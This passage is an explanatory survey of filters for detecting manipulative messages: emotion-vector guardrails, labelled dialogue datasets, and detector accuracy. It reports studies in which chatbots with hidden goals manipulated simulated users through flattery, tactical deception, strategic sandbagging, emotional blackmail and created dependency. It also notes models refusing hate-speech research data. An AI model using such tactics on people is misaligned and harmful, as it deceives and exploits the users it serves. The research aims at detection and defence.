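The 2024 paper includes a rewrite of Wordsworth's "To My Sister", a cheerful poem about the first mild day of March. In the despair version, the day is dim, the redbreast mourns in a dying larch, and the sister must put on grey clothes instead of her "woodland dress". GPT-4 kept the poem's structure and mostly changed the emotional words. If the other rewrites are similar, DIKE learns to recognise despair from examples a model wrote on request, and real letters may express it less obviously.

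The guardrail is a range of acceptable levels. Chang's example is G = [Ψ4, Ψ7], where Ψ stands for the spectrum, so levels 4 to 7 are acceptable and levels 1 to 3 are violations. An administrator can set a different range for a particular topic or country. If a text falls outside the range, DIKE proposes a change to its emotions, ERIS challenges the proposal, and DIKE rewrites the text to match what they agree on. If they can't agree, human moderators take over.

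Unlike the single threshold in IBM's service, a range has both a lower and an upper limit, so an administrator could rule out both gloomy and gushing messages. This only helps if the behaviours that matter can be measured on a single scale, which is doubtful for manipulation.

### The loan letters as vectors

An invented example shows the arithmetic. It uses five emotions in a fixed order (fear, guilt, sadness, calm, joy) and only two behaviours, with these reference vectors:

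- pressing: (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0)
- plain: (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1)

Chang doesn't specify how DIKE measures similarity. A common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two numbers for each emotion. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If no entry is negative, the result ranges from 0, when the vectors have no emotion in common, to 1, when their proportions are identical.

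Suppose DIKE assigns version B, with its appeal to family, the vector (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0). Compared with "pressing", the numerator is 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.34. The vectors' lengths are about 0.583 and 0.6, and their product is about 0.35, so the similarity is about 0.34 / 0.35 ≈ 0.97. The table adds version C and two of the hard cases from the previous section, also with invented vectors.

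| Message | Emotion vector | Similarity to pressing | Similarity to plain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, version B | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.97 | 0.29 | Flagged |
| Loan, version C | (0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.23 | 0.99 | Passed |
| Fire warning | (0.8, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.86 | 0.27 | Flagged |
| Admitted guilt trip | (0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.53 | 0.14 | Flagged |

The filter catches version B. Version C passes with a nearly perfect score for plainness because a missing fee has no emotional tone. Version A would presumably get almost the same vector as version C. The filter also flags the honest fire warning.

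The guilt trip shows what BEAM's gap could cost. If guilt is missing from every vector, the message's similarity to "pressing" drops to 0.27 and its similarity to "plain" rises to 0.78, so it passes. (Version B would still be caught by its fear alone.)

Cosine similarity also ignores the strength of emotions. A letter with a tenth as much of every emotion as version B would have the vector (0.04, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0) and still score 0.97, because the proportions are the same. This is a problem for DIKE, which is meant to place texts on a scale of intensity. DIKE might still distinguish mild from severe pressure if they involve different mixtures of emotions, or it could use a measure that takes the vector's length into account.

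### Why go through emotions at all?

A simpler filter would use a language model to classify a letter directly as pressing or not. Chang calls this direct mapping coarse and argues for a finer one that uses emotions as an intermediate step.

His main argument is that people can interpret the result. An administrator can look at the vector to see why version B failed, and find fear and guilt at 0.4 each. If the lender objects, they can argue about those two numbers or about where the acceptable range should end. A bare "unsafe" gives them much less to discuss. This is a real advantage, although OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can explain its verdicts too, in sentences. Numbers are easier to compare across thousands of letters, but they are only useful if the emotion readings are right, and a score of 0.4 can look precise even when the reading is poor.

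Pooling many samples should also make the reference vectors steadier than any single reading. Suppose that 27 of the 54 rewritten letters at one level contain fear, and that GPT-4 misjudges each letter one time in five, either missing fear or finding fear that isn't there. Many of these errors cancel out, so its total will usually be within about three of 27. When GPT-4 is asked about only one letter, there are no other errors to offset a mistake.

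Pooling cancels only random errors. If GPT-4 consistently mistakes formal politeness for coldness, more letters won't help. Pooling also improves only one side of the comparison, because the new letter is still read only once in step 4. An operator could have GPT-4 read the letter several times, or use several models, but Chang doesn't describe DIKE doing this.

Chang also cites psychological theories, including one by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore that people use their current feelings as information when they make judgements. He concludes that changing the emotion changes the behaviour. In his plain-language summary, he compares the framework to people learning to pause when they're angry so that they don't say something hurtful. That analogy is about the speaker's feelings, but the reader's feelings matter most in a manipulative letter.

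### Expressed and aroused emotion

A text expresses an emotion when it presents the writer as feeling it, and arouses an emotion when the reader comes to feel it. The two can differ. A widow's letter may express grief and arouse sympathy. The coercive letter from the previous section ("sign, or we will tell your employer about your debts") expresses hardly any emotion but could terrify the reader.

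Whether the vector measures expressed or aroused emotion can reverse the verdict. If it measures the emotion the coercive letter expresses, it might be (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0), which has a similarity of 0.18 to "pressing" and 0.98 to "plain", so the letter would pass. If it measures the emotion the letter arouses, it might be (0.8, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0), the same as the fire warning's, and the letter would fail.

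Chang draws this distinction once, when he lists the emotions underlying a hostile statement about immigrants separately from those it may arouse in an audience. The rest of the method is less clear. In step 2, GPT-4 identifies emotions "present in the text", which sounds like expressed emotion. But when DIKE checks a new document, Chang calls the result an "emotional response vector", which sounds more like the reader's reaction. His experiment deals with expressed emotion, since every level in it concerns what the letter-writer expresses or communicates.

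If Schwarz and Clore are right, a filter against manipulation should measure the emotion a message arouses in the reader, because that emotion affects the reader's decision. Version B of the lender's letter can work even if the lender feels no guilt.

The emotion a message arouses is harder to measure than the emotion it expresses, because it varies from reader to reader. Researchers could ask a panel of people what they felt after reading each message and use the average as the emotion vector. They could also have a language model predict the reaction, then check its predictions against real readers. Measuring expressed emotion instead probably works for some messages. For example, "Hurry, time is running out!" both expresses urgency and tends to cause it. This substitute fails when a writer arouses emotion while expressing little, as a skilled manipulator may well do.

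### What the love-letter experiment found

Chang planned to test the framework on hate speech. GPT-4 and Gemini, Google's language model, consistently refused to process it, so he used love letters from the data-sharing site Kaggle instead.

In Chang's experiment, GPT-4 rewrote 54 long letters, supplemented by twelve famous love poems, and Chang kept 24 letters for testing. Chang's slides for ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2025, mention 9,700 communications, which is the size of the collection. The 2024 and 2025 papers give the same figures for the experiment, so the slides don't reflect a larger test.

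When Chang asked GPT-4 directly which emotions belong to each level, it matched sad levels with sad emotions and happy levels with happy ones. The rewritten letters were more mixed, and the despairing ones often contained love and joy as well. In a letter from Zelda Sayre to F. Scott Fitzgerald, Chang finds love at 1, happiness at 0.6, anxiety at −0.3 and despair at −1. A single label would lose most of that information, which is a good argument for using a vector. But the mixture also makes step 4 harder, because if letters of despair and letters of joy both contain plenty of love, their reference vectors overlap, and a small error in measuring the emotions can move a letter a long way along the scale.

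DIKE classified the 24 test letters 11.3 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4 prompted without worked examples. The correct level for each letter was an average of ratings from GPT-4, Gemini and five university students.

A gain of 11.3 points on 24 letters comes to 2.7 letters. If each letter were scored as right or wrong, the gain would have to be a whole number of letters, and the nearest possibilities are two letters (8.3 points) and three (12.5 points). Chang doesn't explain how he scored accuracy, but he may have given partial credit for near misses or averaged several runs.

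The difference is small enough to be luck, whatever the method. Suppose DIKE was right on three letters where GPT-4 was wrong, and the two did equally well on the other 21. If neither method were better, DIKE would still do better on all three one time in eight. Chang reports an error bar of 5 per cent, which he attributes to mixed emotions in the letters and variation between annotators. A wider set of letters could still give a quite different gain.

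Chang also reports the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly they are spread over the seven levels. If p is the share of letters that a method puts at one level, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the levels. It is 0 if every letter gets the same level and about 2.81 if the letters are spread evenly over all seven. The entropy was 1.80 for GPT-4, 2.13 for DIKE and 2.56 for the human annotators. GPT-4 often chose one of two extreme categories.

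Chang treats DIKE's higher entropy as an advantage, a sign that it can handle complex emotional states. But a program that picked levels at random would score close to 2.81, higher than any of the judges. Chang also attributes the students' still higher entropy to subjectivity, so he counts the same measure in DIKE's favour and against the students. The comparison between DIKE and the students is more useful. DIKE's spread was closer to theirs than GPT-4's was, which is mildly encouraging, but two judges can use each level the same number of times and still disagree about every letter.

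It is hard to say how far the students agreed with one another. Each student had to rank the three strongest of the seven sentiments in a letter. In an analysis of 12 letters, "joyful" came up in 11 and "longing" in nine. Some of this variety comes from the instructions, since nobody could pick just one sentiment. Chang says that the standard deviation of the final ratings was below 0.3, or about one level, but he gives no kappa. A difference of one level is enough to move a letter from neutral, which the example range allows, to wishful, which it doesn't.

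The biggest disagreement between DIKE and GPT-4 was much larger than that. In one test letter, the writer claims to have the makings of an accomplished flirt but would rather give up the game and "lose everything to you". DIKE rated the letter as wishful, at −0.3, and GPT-4 rated it as joyful affection, at 1. If levels 4 to 7 were acceptable, DIKE would flag the letter and GPT-4 would pass it. In a debate with ERIS, the two sides concluded that the letter was a mixture of wishfulness and joyful affection. That may be the best description of it, but a guardrail still has to either flag the letter or pass it.

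### GPT-4 on both sides of the test

GPT-4 wrote the training letters, labelled their emotions, helped to set the correct answers and served as the baseline for comparison. If it represents longing in an unusual way, that bias will affect the rewritten letters, the emotion counts and some of the correct answers. DIKE could then score well by matching GPT-4's judgements, even if people would judge the letters differently.

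It is unclear how much weight GPT-4 had in the answer key. The 2024 paper describes the ratings as coming from three sources, which suggests that GPT-4 counted for a third and the two language models together for two thirds. If each of the seven raters had equal weight, GPT-4 counted for only a seventh. Chang defends the mixture by arguing that human annotators vary a good deal while a trained classifier gives the same answer each time, but a classifier can also make the same mistake each time.

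This overlap doesn't explain DIKE's 11.3-point gain. GPT-4's contribution to the answer key should have helped the GPT-4 baseline at least as much as it helped DIKE, so the true gain could be larger. But neither accuracy figure is a good measure of agreement with people. Scoring both methods against only the students' ratings, which Chang already had, would have been a better test. Using a different model to label the emotions would improve it further.

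### From love letters to manipulation

The slides list the identification of manipulative communication as one of the framework's innovations, but the experiment included no text chosen for being manipulative. Chang argues that what he learned about love can help analyse the opposite sentiment. Even if that is true of hate, manipulation is different from hate. Flattery, for example, can be affectionate, much like the friendly letter in Version B.

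Chang acknowledged in 2024 that his pilot studies could not definitively prove that the framework's parts were superior, and the 2025 paper presents the work as a test of feasibility. As a feasibility test, it shows that a program can sort letters by expressed emotion somewhat as people do. It is still unclear whether a program can sort messages by how manipulative they are. The refusals on hate speech are also a practical problem, because a guardrail that depends on a commercial chatbot can't screen text that the chatbot refuses to process. A model built for moderation would presumably refuse less often.

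The choice of spectrum could do more damage than any error in the readings. If the example range of levels 4 to 7 is applied to the despair-to-joy spectrum, the filter flags a man who writes "My brother died on Tuesday and I don't know how to go on", because his message falls at level 1. A chatbot that tells a lonely customer how wonderful he is, and how happy his visits make it, reaches level 7 and passes. Chang introduces the range mainly to explain his notation, so he may not have meant it for this spectrum. But he does name despair, along with hate, as an undesirable behaviour that the framework should correct.

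A spectrum of pressure would suit the loan letters better. Chang briefly mentions one that runs from highly assertive to highly conciliatory. A lender's regulator could have GPT-4 rewrite ordinary loan offers at seven levels of pressure, then check whether real borrowers feel more pressure from the letters at the top than from those at the bottom. This spectrum would probably catch version B, but it would miss "You're far too clever to need the small print", which pressures the reader without sounding assertive.

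To catch that sentence, the regulator would need a second spectrum for flattery, and perhaps others for shame and false comfort. A letter would have to stay within the acceptable range for each spectrum, so false alarms would add up. If each of five spectra wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless letters, and the errors were independent, the filter would flag about 23 per cent of them. The spectra would also amount to something close to a list of manipulative tactics, which a classifier could detect directly, without measuring emotions first.

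## Recognising manipulative tactics in text

A guardrail can also look for manipulative tactics, which are named, recurring ways of manipulating people, rather than emotions. In version B of the loan letter, it would label "Hurry, time is running out!" as "false urgency" and the sentence about the reader's family as "guilt-tripping", instead of scoring the letter 0.4 for fear and 0.4 for guilt. The lender could then dispute the label on a particular sentence. But these labels only help if people who read the same message tend to choose the same ones, and so far they often don't.

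### Propaganda in news and on Telegram

Much of the early work was on propaganda. In 2020, SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, ran a task in which programs had to find propaganda passages in news articles and label each with one of 14 techniques, such as loaded language or an appeal to fear. Later editions added memes and more languages.

In 2025, a shared task at the UNLP workshop on Ukrainian language processing set similar problems for posts on the messaging app Telegram. Programs had to identify the rhetorical and stylistic techniques in a post and mark the words that carried them. *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) describes an entry that came second in naming techniques and third in marking words. The team fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma 2, training it further on labelled examples, then refined its answers using a second classifier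 and tuned thresholds. To mark the words, they trained another model to label each token as manipulative or not.

Marking the words would be useful for version B, because a filter could flag the last two sentences but not the loan's figures. It's less useful in a conversation, where pressure can build up over several turns that each look harmless.

### Four thousand film dialogues

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *MentalManip*, a dataset of conversations that much of the later work uses. They define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Read literally, this definition covers a lot of honest selling. For example, Version A of the loan letter changes how the reader perceives the loan, and the lender benefits if she signs. The annotators presumably relied on their ordinary sense of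 "manipulation" instead.

The dataset took several steps to build.

1. The researchers started with 220,579 exchanges from 617 film scripts and replaced the characters' names with "Person1" and "Person2".
2. Manipulation is sparse even in films, so they searched for 175 phrases that often occur in it, such as "nobody cares about me".
3. They also had GPT-4 flag manipulative dialogues. When they checked 1,378 of these by hand, only 464 were manipulative. They used the checked dialogues to train a smaller classifier, which filtered the rest of GPT-4's selection.
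4. Seventeen college students labelled the 4,876 dialogues that remained, with three students on each. A student who saw manipulation could choose up to three techniques and, if there was a victim, up to two vulnerabilities.
5. After a quality review, 4,000 dialogues were left.

The 11 techniques are denial, evasion, feigning innocence, rationalisation, playing the victim, playing the servant, shaming or belittling, intimidation, brandishing anger, accusation, and persuasion or seduction. The five vulnerabilities are over-responsibility, over-intellectualisation, naivety, low self-esteem, and dependency. Version B would probably count as shaming aimed at a reader's sense of responsibility.

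The students reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.596 on whether a dialogue was manipulative. They agreed less on which technique was used. About 70 per cent of the 4,000 dialogues have a majority label of "manipulative", but only 54 per cent have a technique that at least two students chose. So in roughly a quarter of the manipulative dialogues, most of the students saw manipulation but no two agreed on what kind it was.

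Wang and colleagues also tested how well language models could detect manipulation. On the 2,915 dialogues where all three students agreed, a program that always answered "manipulative" would be right 69 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right 66 per cent of the time with no examples in its instructions and 72 per cent with three. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 did best, at 77 per cent.

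GPT-4 Turbo also wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, or 35 per cent. Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 flagged nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to mistake swearing and other toxic language for manipulation. A guardrail that makes this mistake would flag an honest but bad-tempered complaint, and might miss a guilt trip that is politely worded.

Naming the technique was harder still. GPT-4 Turbo caught 88 per cent of cases of playing the victim, but only 6 per cent of its flags for that technique were correct. For persuasion or seduction, 78 per cent of its flags were correct, but it missed most cases.

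When Wang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier over the dialogues, the manipulative and harmless ones had similar mixtures of dominant emotions, with joy and anger the most common in both. They concluded that emotion classification alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. This is a problem for Chang's proposal to measure emotions in a filter like DIKE, though not a decisive one. The classifier gave each whole dialogue one dominant emotion, whereas Chang uses a list of several. The harmless dialogues were also unusually hard cases, since most had been selected by a search for manipulative language.

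### Three attempts at a better detector

Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, tried to improve detection by changing the instructions given to GPT-4. The model first summarises each person's intentions separately, based on the whole conversation. It then receives the conversation again with both summaries and decides whether there is manipulation. The idea comes from psychological research suggesting that people who are good at working out others' intentions are harder to manipulate.

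On a sample of the unanimous film dialogues, this raised accuracy from 67.7 to 72.6 per cent. Missed cases fell from 187 to 130, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110. Ma and colleagues think the drop in missed cases justifies the extra false alarms because early detection matters in mental health care.

The reported scores imply that GPT-4 originally missed about 31 per cent of the manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged about 35 per cent of the harmless ones. The paper describes the false-negative rate as almost twice the false-positive rate, but this is true only of the raw counts, 187 and 96, and the sample had more than twice as many manipulative dialogues as harmless ones. Adding the summaries lowered the false-negative rate to about 21 per cent but raised the false-positive rate to about 41 per cent. On a platform where most messages are harmless, the rise in false positives could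 easily matter more than the fall in false negatives.

The summaries may also introduce errors. Two people who read 50 manipulative dialogues agreed on who was manipulating whom in 74 per cent of them. After the two settled their differences, GPT-4's summaries matched their agreed answers in 82 per cent of the dialogues.

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses reality television instead of films. Its MultiManip dataset has 220 conversations among several people, taken from transcripts of *Survivor*, a show in which contestants scheme to avoid elimination. A language model picked out promising passages, and five students labelled them for manipulation and for 11 techniques. The final set has equal numbers of manipulative and harmless conversations. Agreement among the students, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.429. They found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to label,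 and had more difficulty with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Feigned innocence is probably hard to label because it can be worded in the same way as a sincere denial.

The SELF-PERCEPT method borrows from a theory that people work out their own attitudes by observing their own behaviour. In the first stage, the model lists what each person says and does, including non-verbal cues such as a sigh, and notes where words and actions conflict. In the second, it infers each person's attitude from that list and identifies any manipulation. A text filter would often have less to work with, because text such as a loan letter doesn't record the writer's non-verbal cues.

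With GPT-4o, SELF-PERCEPT named techniques in MultiManip with 42 per cent accuracy, compared with 34 per cent for step-by-step reasoning alone and 27 per cent for direct answers. It also beat step-by-step reasoning on the film dialogues, by 45 to 35 per cent. The published F1 score for MultiManip, 0.37, is harder to interpret because it's higher than both the precision (0.31) and the recall (0.20), which can't happen if all three use the same kind of average. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that 220 conversations are too few for much statistical confidence.

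The largest of these datasets is ReaMent. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, sampled 102,000 dialogues from automatic transcripts of unscripted talk in web videos. They filtered these with a language model and the phrases from MentalManip, then added some dialogues that the filter had not flagged. Twelve students labelled 9,401 candidates, again with three students per dialogue, and the researchers kept 5,000. The labels record whether a dialogue contains manipulation, but not which technique the speaker uses.

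Fleiss' kappa among ReaMent's annotators was 0.52, even though Gao and colleagues had accepted only people who matched MentalManip's labels on at least 85 of 100 test dialogues. That requirement should have raised agreement by removing people who understood manipulation differently. It also means that ReaMent isn't a fully independent check on MentalManip.

Gao and colleagues then used a large "teacher" model to train much smaller "student" models. The method, MentalMAD, has three stages.

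1. The teacher combines pairs of dialogues that have the same label into new dialogues, which should keep that label. When three people checked 200 of these, at least two of them thought the label still fitted in 186.
2. For each dialogue, the teacher explains the correct label. It also writes a wrong explanation and then criticises it. The criticism is there because harmless dialogues are hard to explain: there is little to say about one beyond listing what it lacks.
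3. The student first learns to criticise wrong explanations, give correct ones and answer yes or no. Training then drops the criticism, and finally the explanations, so that the student ends by practising only the yes-or-no answer.

The best student model, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, correctly classified 81 per cent of the ReaMent dialogues that all three annotators had labelled the same way. GPT-5 Chat correctly classified 71 per cent, about what it would have scored by always answering "manipulative". Its precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 85 per cent of the non-manipulative dialogues, while the student model flagged 23 per cent.

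The student models had trained on ReaMent's labels, while GPT-5 Chat received no examples. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what these particular annotators count as manipulative, so the result doesn't show that small models understand manipulation better than large ones. In one film dialogue in the paper, a character urges another to join his cause because "This is survival". The dialogue is labelled "manipulative", and the student model gives the same label, citing the appeal to a shared identity and the noble framing, both of which also appear in many sincere political speeches.

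Annotators disagreed on a third of ReaMent's dialogues, and Gao and colleagues also left these hard cases out of their test. A working guardrail would have to judge them too.

### Which tactics belong on the list

The lists of tactics differ in structure as well as length. PUPPET, the taxonomy from Shen and colleagues' study of chatbots with hidden goals, has 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* groups them into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. In interviews about an early version of the interface, people found these three groups easier to follow than the full list.

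CogManip, the benchmark by Yue and colleagues, has 15 strategies in three groups:

- **Cognitive and information:** fabrication, faking authority, doubling down, denying facts, obfuscation, and blaming a problem on the user's own sensitivity or selfishness.
- **Affective and psychological:** agreeing with a user's mistakes, excessive flattery or empathy, false urgency, creating dependency, and emotional blackmail.
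- **Strategic:** bluffing, feint and bait, tactical deception, and strategic sandbagging, which in this list means appearing neutral while steering towards a chosen conclusion.

PUPPET separates a tactic from the purpose it serves by listing five hidden incentives on their own, while CogManip includes some of the purpose in the strategy. A reader can see flattery in a sentence, but can't identify sandbagging without knowing that the speaker has a goal. PUPPET's division suits a text filter better, because the filter could report the tactic without judging the purpose.

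*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) lists ten "hidden intentions" that a chatbot's replies may carry. The list groups fear, guilt and urgency under emotional manipulation but has separate categories for commercial and political manipulation. It also includes insecure code and excessive refusals, which few people would call manipulation.

The table applies three of the lists to examples from earlier sections. Other readings are possible, which is part of the difficulty of recognising manipulative tactics.

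| Example | MentalManip | CogManip | Hidden intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hurry, time is running out!" | No close match | False urgency | Emotional manipulation |
| "If you cared about your family you would sign tonight" | Shaming, accusation or both | Emotional blackmail | Emotional manipulation |
| Insincere praise before a request | Persuasion or seduction | Excessive flattery | Selective personalisation |
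| Leaving out the $150 fee | Evasion, if the reader had asked about fees | Perhaps tactical deception | Perhaps commercial manipulation |

Version B gets two labels from CogManip and one from the list of hidden intentions. A program trained on MentalManip might detect the guilt but miss the false urgency. The omission in version C fits none of the lists well.

### What CogManip found in 2026 models

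Yue and colleagues used their list of strategies to measure how manipulative chatbots are. GPT-4o scored each four-turn conversation between a model and its simulated user from 0 to 10 on every strategy, for a maximum total of 150. Of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30, significantly above the other nine. GPT-5.4 was among those nine despite being one of the most capable models tested, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

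Excessive flattery or empathy, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging were the most common strategies, each averaging more than 3 points. Doubling down and flatly denying facts never appeared in 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues suggest that standard safety training penalises such blatant tactics but leaves subtler ones. If they're right, a guardrail tuned to crude gaslighting would catch little in these models. Obfuscation was more common early in a conversation, while emotional blackmail and dependency mostly came later, so a filter that checks only the first reply would miss them.

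Each model's instructions gave it a hidden goal, described the user's weaknesses, and forbade it to mention that it was guiding the user, so these scores don't measure how chatbots behave in ordinary use. In a further test on DeepSeek-V3.2, instructions to respect the user's autonomy cut its average score for creating dependency by 1.41 points, and instructions to push for a particular outcome raised it by 0.70. The same changes hardly affected how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

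The scoring rules also pushed the totals up. The English version of GPT-4o's instructions included "Do not give 0 lightly" and a request to find as many strategies as possible. One example of subtle manipulation was a single extra empathetic sentence, if the model being scored had planned it as a tactic. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the totals, although it also depends on GPT-4o's judgement.

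Fourteen people scored 1,680 conversations to check GPT-4o's judgement. Some gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120, and two people scoring the same conversations could have quite different scoring habits. After the researchers adjusted for these habits, the human scores had a correlation of 0.459 with GPT-4o's. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the automated scores are reliable. It is strong evidence that the two sets of scores are related, but one set accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

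### When labellers disagree

The pilot for the DISARM interface is probably the clearest evidence that tactic labels can be unreliable. Its developers wanted a classifier that could infer tactics and hidden incentives from the conversation alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed with a kappa of only 0.352 to 0.486. A language-model classifier's agreement with them was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.010 to 0.106, and the developers dropped it.

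| Texts | Who judged | Main question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Three students per dialogue | Is there manipulation? | 0.596 |
| ReaMent | Three students per dialogue | Is there manipulation? | 0.52 |
| MultiManip | Five students per dialogue | Is there manipulation, and of what kind? | 0.429 |
| DISARM pilot | Two of the researchers | Which tactics and incentives? | 0.352 to 0.486 |
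| DISARM pilot | Language model against the researchers | Which tactics and incentives? | 0.010 to 0.106 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the texts and label sets differ. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people can often sense something is wrong with a message but find it harder to say what. A lack of training seems an unlikely explanation, because the two researchers were designing a system around these tactics, which gave them an advantage over most annotators.

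Overlapping categories are a more likely cause of disagreement between annotators. "If you cared about your family you would sign tonight" shames the reader, accuses her of not caring and threatens her with guilt, so two annotators could understand it the same way and still choose different labels. Merging the labels into one category, such as emotional pressure, would remove that disagreement but lose some detail. It wouldn't help when annotators disagree about whether the sender is sincere.

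The near-zero result for the language model is harder to explain, since the same kind of model does at least somewhat better than chance on the film dialogues. The pilot suggests that a model can explain each label fluently even when its labels are almost unrelated to the ones people would choose, but one pilot with 100 replies can't show that the task is impossible.

DISARM avoided the problem by using the chatbot's own plan. The chatbot had to choose at most one tactic and one incentive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed these choices as tags. In interviews with 12 people, nobody rejected a tag outright, and several said the tags matched what they had already sensed. This is encouraging for an interface, but agreeing with a tag is much easier than arriving at it yourself. Like the scoring in CogManip, the method depends on access to the chatbot's private reasoning.

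### When manipulation is rare

Srivastav and colleagues tested detection under conditions that should have made it easy. They set up two small language models to include a hidden intention in replies on certain topics but not others. The models produced 4,000 single replies. Half openly expressed an intention, and the researchers knew which half. People checked a tenth of the labels.

Simple classifiers did badly when the topic changed. Their F1 fell below 0.15 for several categories, and they flagged harmless replies that shared only vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. Language models did better as judges, especially when their instructions described the one relevant category. With such instructions, GPT-4.1 missed 12 per cent of the hidden intentions and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless replies. With only a general description of manipulation, it missed 20 per cent and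 wrongly flagged 19 per cent.

The newer model GPT-5.4 changed the balance between false alarms and misses more than it reduced errors overall. With the general description, it wrongly flagged only 10 per cent of harmless replies but missed 27 per cent of the hidden intentions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed 52 per cent, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2 per cent and wrongly flagged 66 per cent. The researchers read the written reasoning of another model, QwQ-32B, and found that it often led the model to treat a manipulative reply as harmless. Some replies may have contained a hidden intention other than the labelled one, so a few of the false alarms were probably correct.

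Those results come from a set in which half the replies are manipulative. For a rarer target, Srivastav and colleagues work out precision with a standard formula:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 messages are manipulative (the prevalence), and that a filter flags 80 per cent of the manipulative messages (its recall) and 10 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It catches 80 of the 100 manipulative messages but also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of its 1,070 flags are right, a precision of about 7 per cent.

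| Manipulative messages in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The filter performs equally well in every row. If 1 per cent of messages are manipulative, half of its flags will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than about 0.8 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, every judge in the study wrongly flagged a far higher share.

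A developer who chose a filter by its F1 on a balanced test could easily pick the wrong one, because the ranking of filters can also reverse when hidden intentions are rare. When GPT-4.1's instructions contained the definitions of all ten categories instead of a general description, its F1 on the balanced set rose from 0.77 to 0.83. It missed fewer hidden intentions, but its false-positive rate rose from 19 to 29 per cent, so at a prevalence of 1 per cent its precision would fall from about 4 to about 3 per cent. In the main comparison, where the ten judges received only the general description, o3 had the lowest F1. At the same 1 per cent prevalence it would have the highest precision, about 14 per cent, because it flagged so little.

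Nobody knows the true prevalence, and it must vary a great deal between services. Srivastav and colleagues expect most of their categories to be rare in normal use, but a regulator checking letters from a lender with a history of complaints might see a prevalence closer to the second row of the table. A filter might also raise fewer false alarms on a real platform than on the film and video datasets, because dialogues found by searching for manipulative phrases are harder to recognise as non-manipulative than everyday messages about train times. However, real manipulation may well be subtler than in Srivastav and colleagues' test, where it was overt and fitted into one reply.

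A second check could help, as in OpenAI's two-stage system for other kinds of content. If a second filter with the same error rates reviewed the 1,070 flagged messages, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, it would keep 64 of the correct flags and only 99 of the false alarms. Precision would rise to 39 per cent, but the two filters together would miss 36 of the 100 manipulative messages. In practice, their mistakes would probably be related, because a heated but honest message that one language model misclassifies as manipulation is likely to be misclassified by another, and perhaps by a tired human reviewer.

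## Whether manipulative tactics predict changed beliefs

Flagging manipulative tactics is worthwhile only if the tactics change what people believe and do, or if using them is wrong in itself. Researchers who test the effect on people measure propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, for example the share of its replies that contain at least one. Efficacy is how far people change their beliefs or actions after talking to the model. In experiments so far, tactics have affected some kinds of behaviour, but propensity and efficacy often don't rise and fall together, so an operator can't reliably estimate the damage by counting the tactics in a transcript.

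### An experiment with 10,101 people

The largest test of both measures is the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which the company released in March 2026. They ran nine experiments with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762).

Each participant began by giving a rating from 0 to 100. In public policy, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

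The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions.

- With tactic instructions, Gemini had a covert goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and orders to use specific manipulative tactics.
- With a covert goal only, Gemini had no orders to use tactics, and its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- With cards, there was no chatbot. People turned over static information cards, which also favoured one side.

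People gave a second rating after at least five exchanges with Gemini or after reading the cards. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the chatbot or the cards favoured. For people who were neutral or already leaned that way, the researchers counted the belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, a person who started at 60 had to reach 80.

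They also measured actions. Participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus payment, ask to see a financial adviser and invest a bonus, or ask to see a health adviser and give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

The table gives the share of people whose beliefs changed, worked out from the study's counts.

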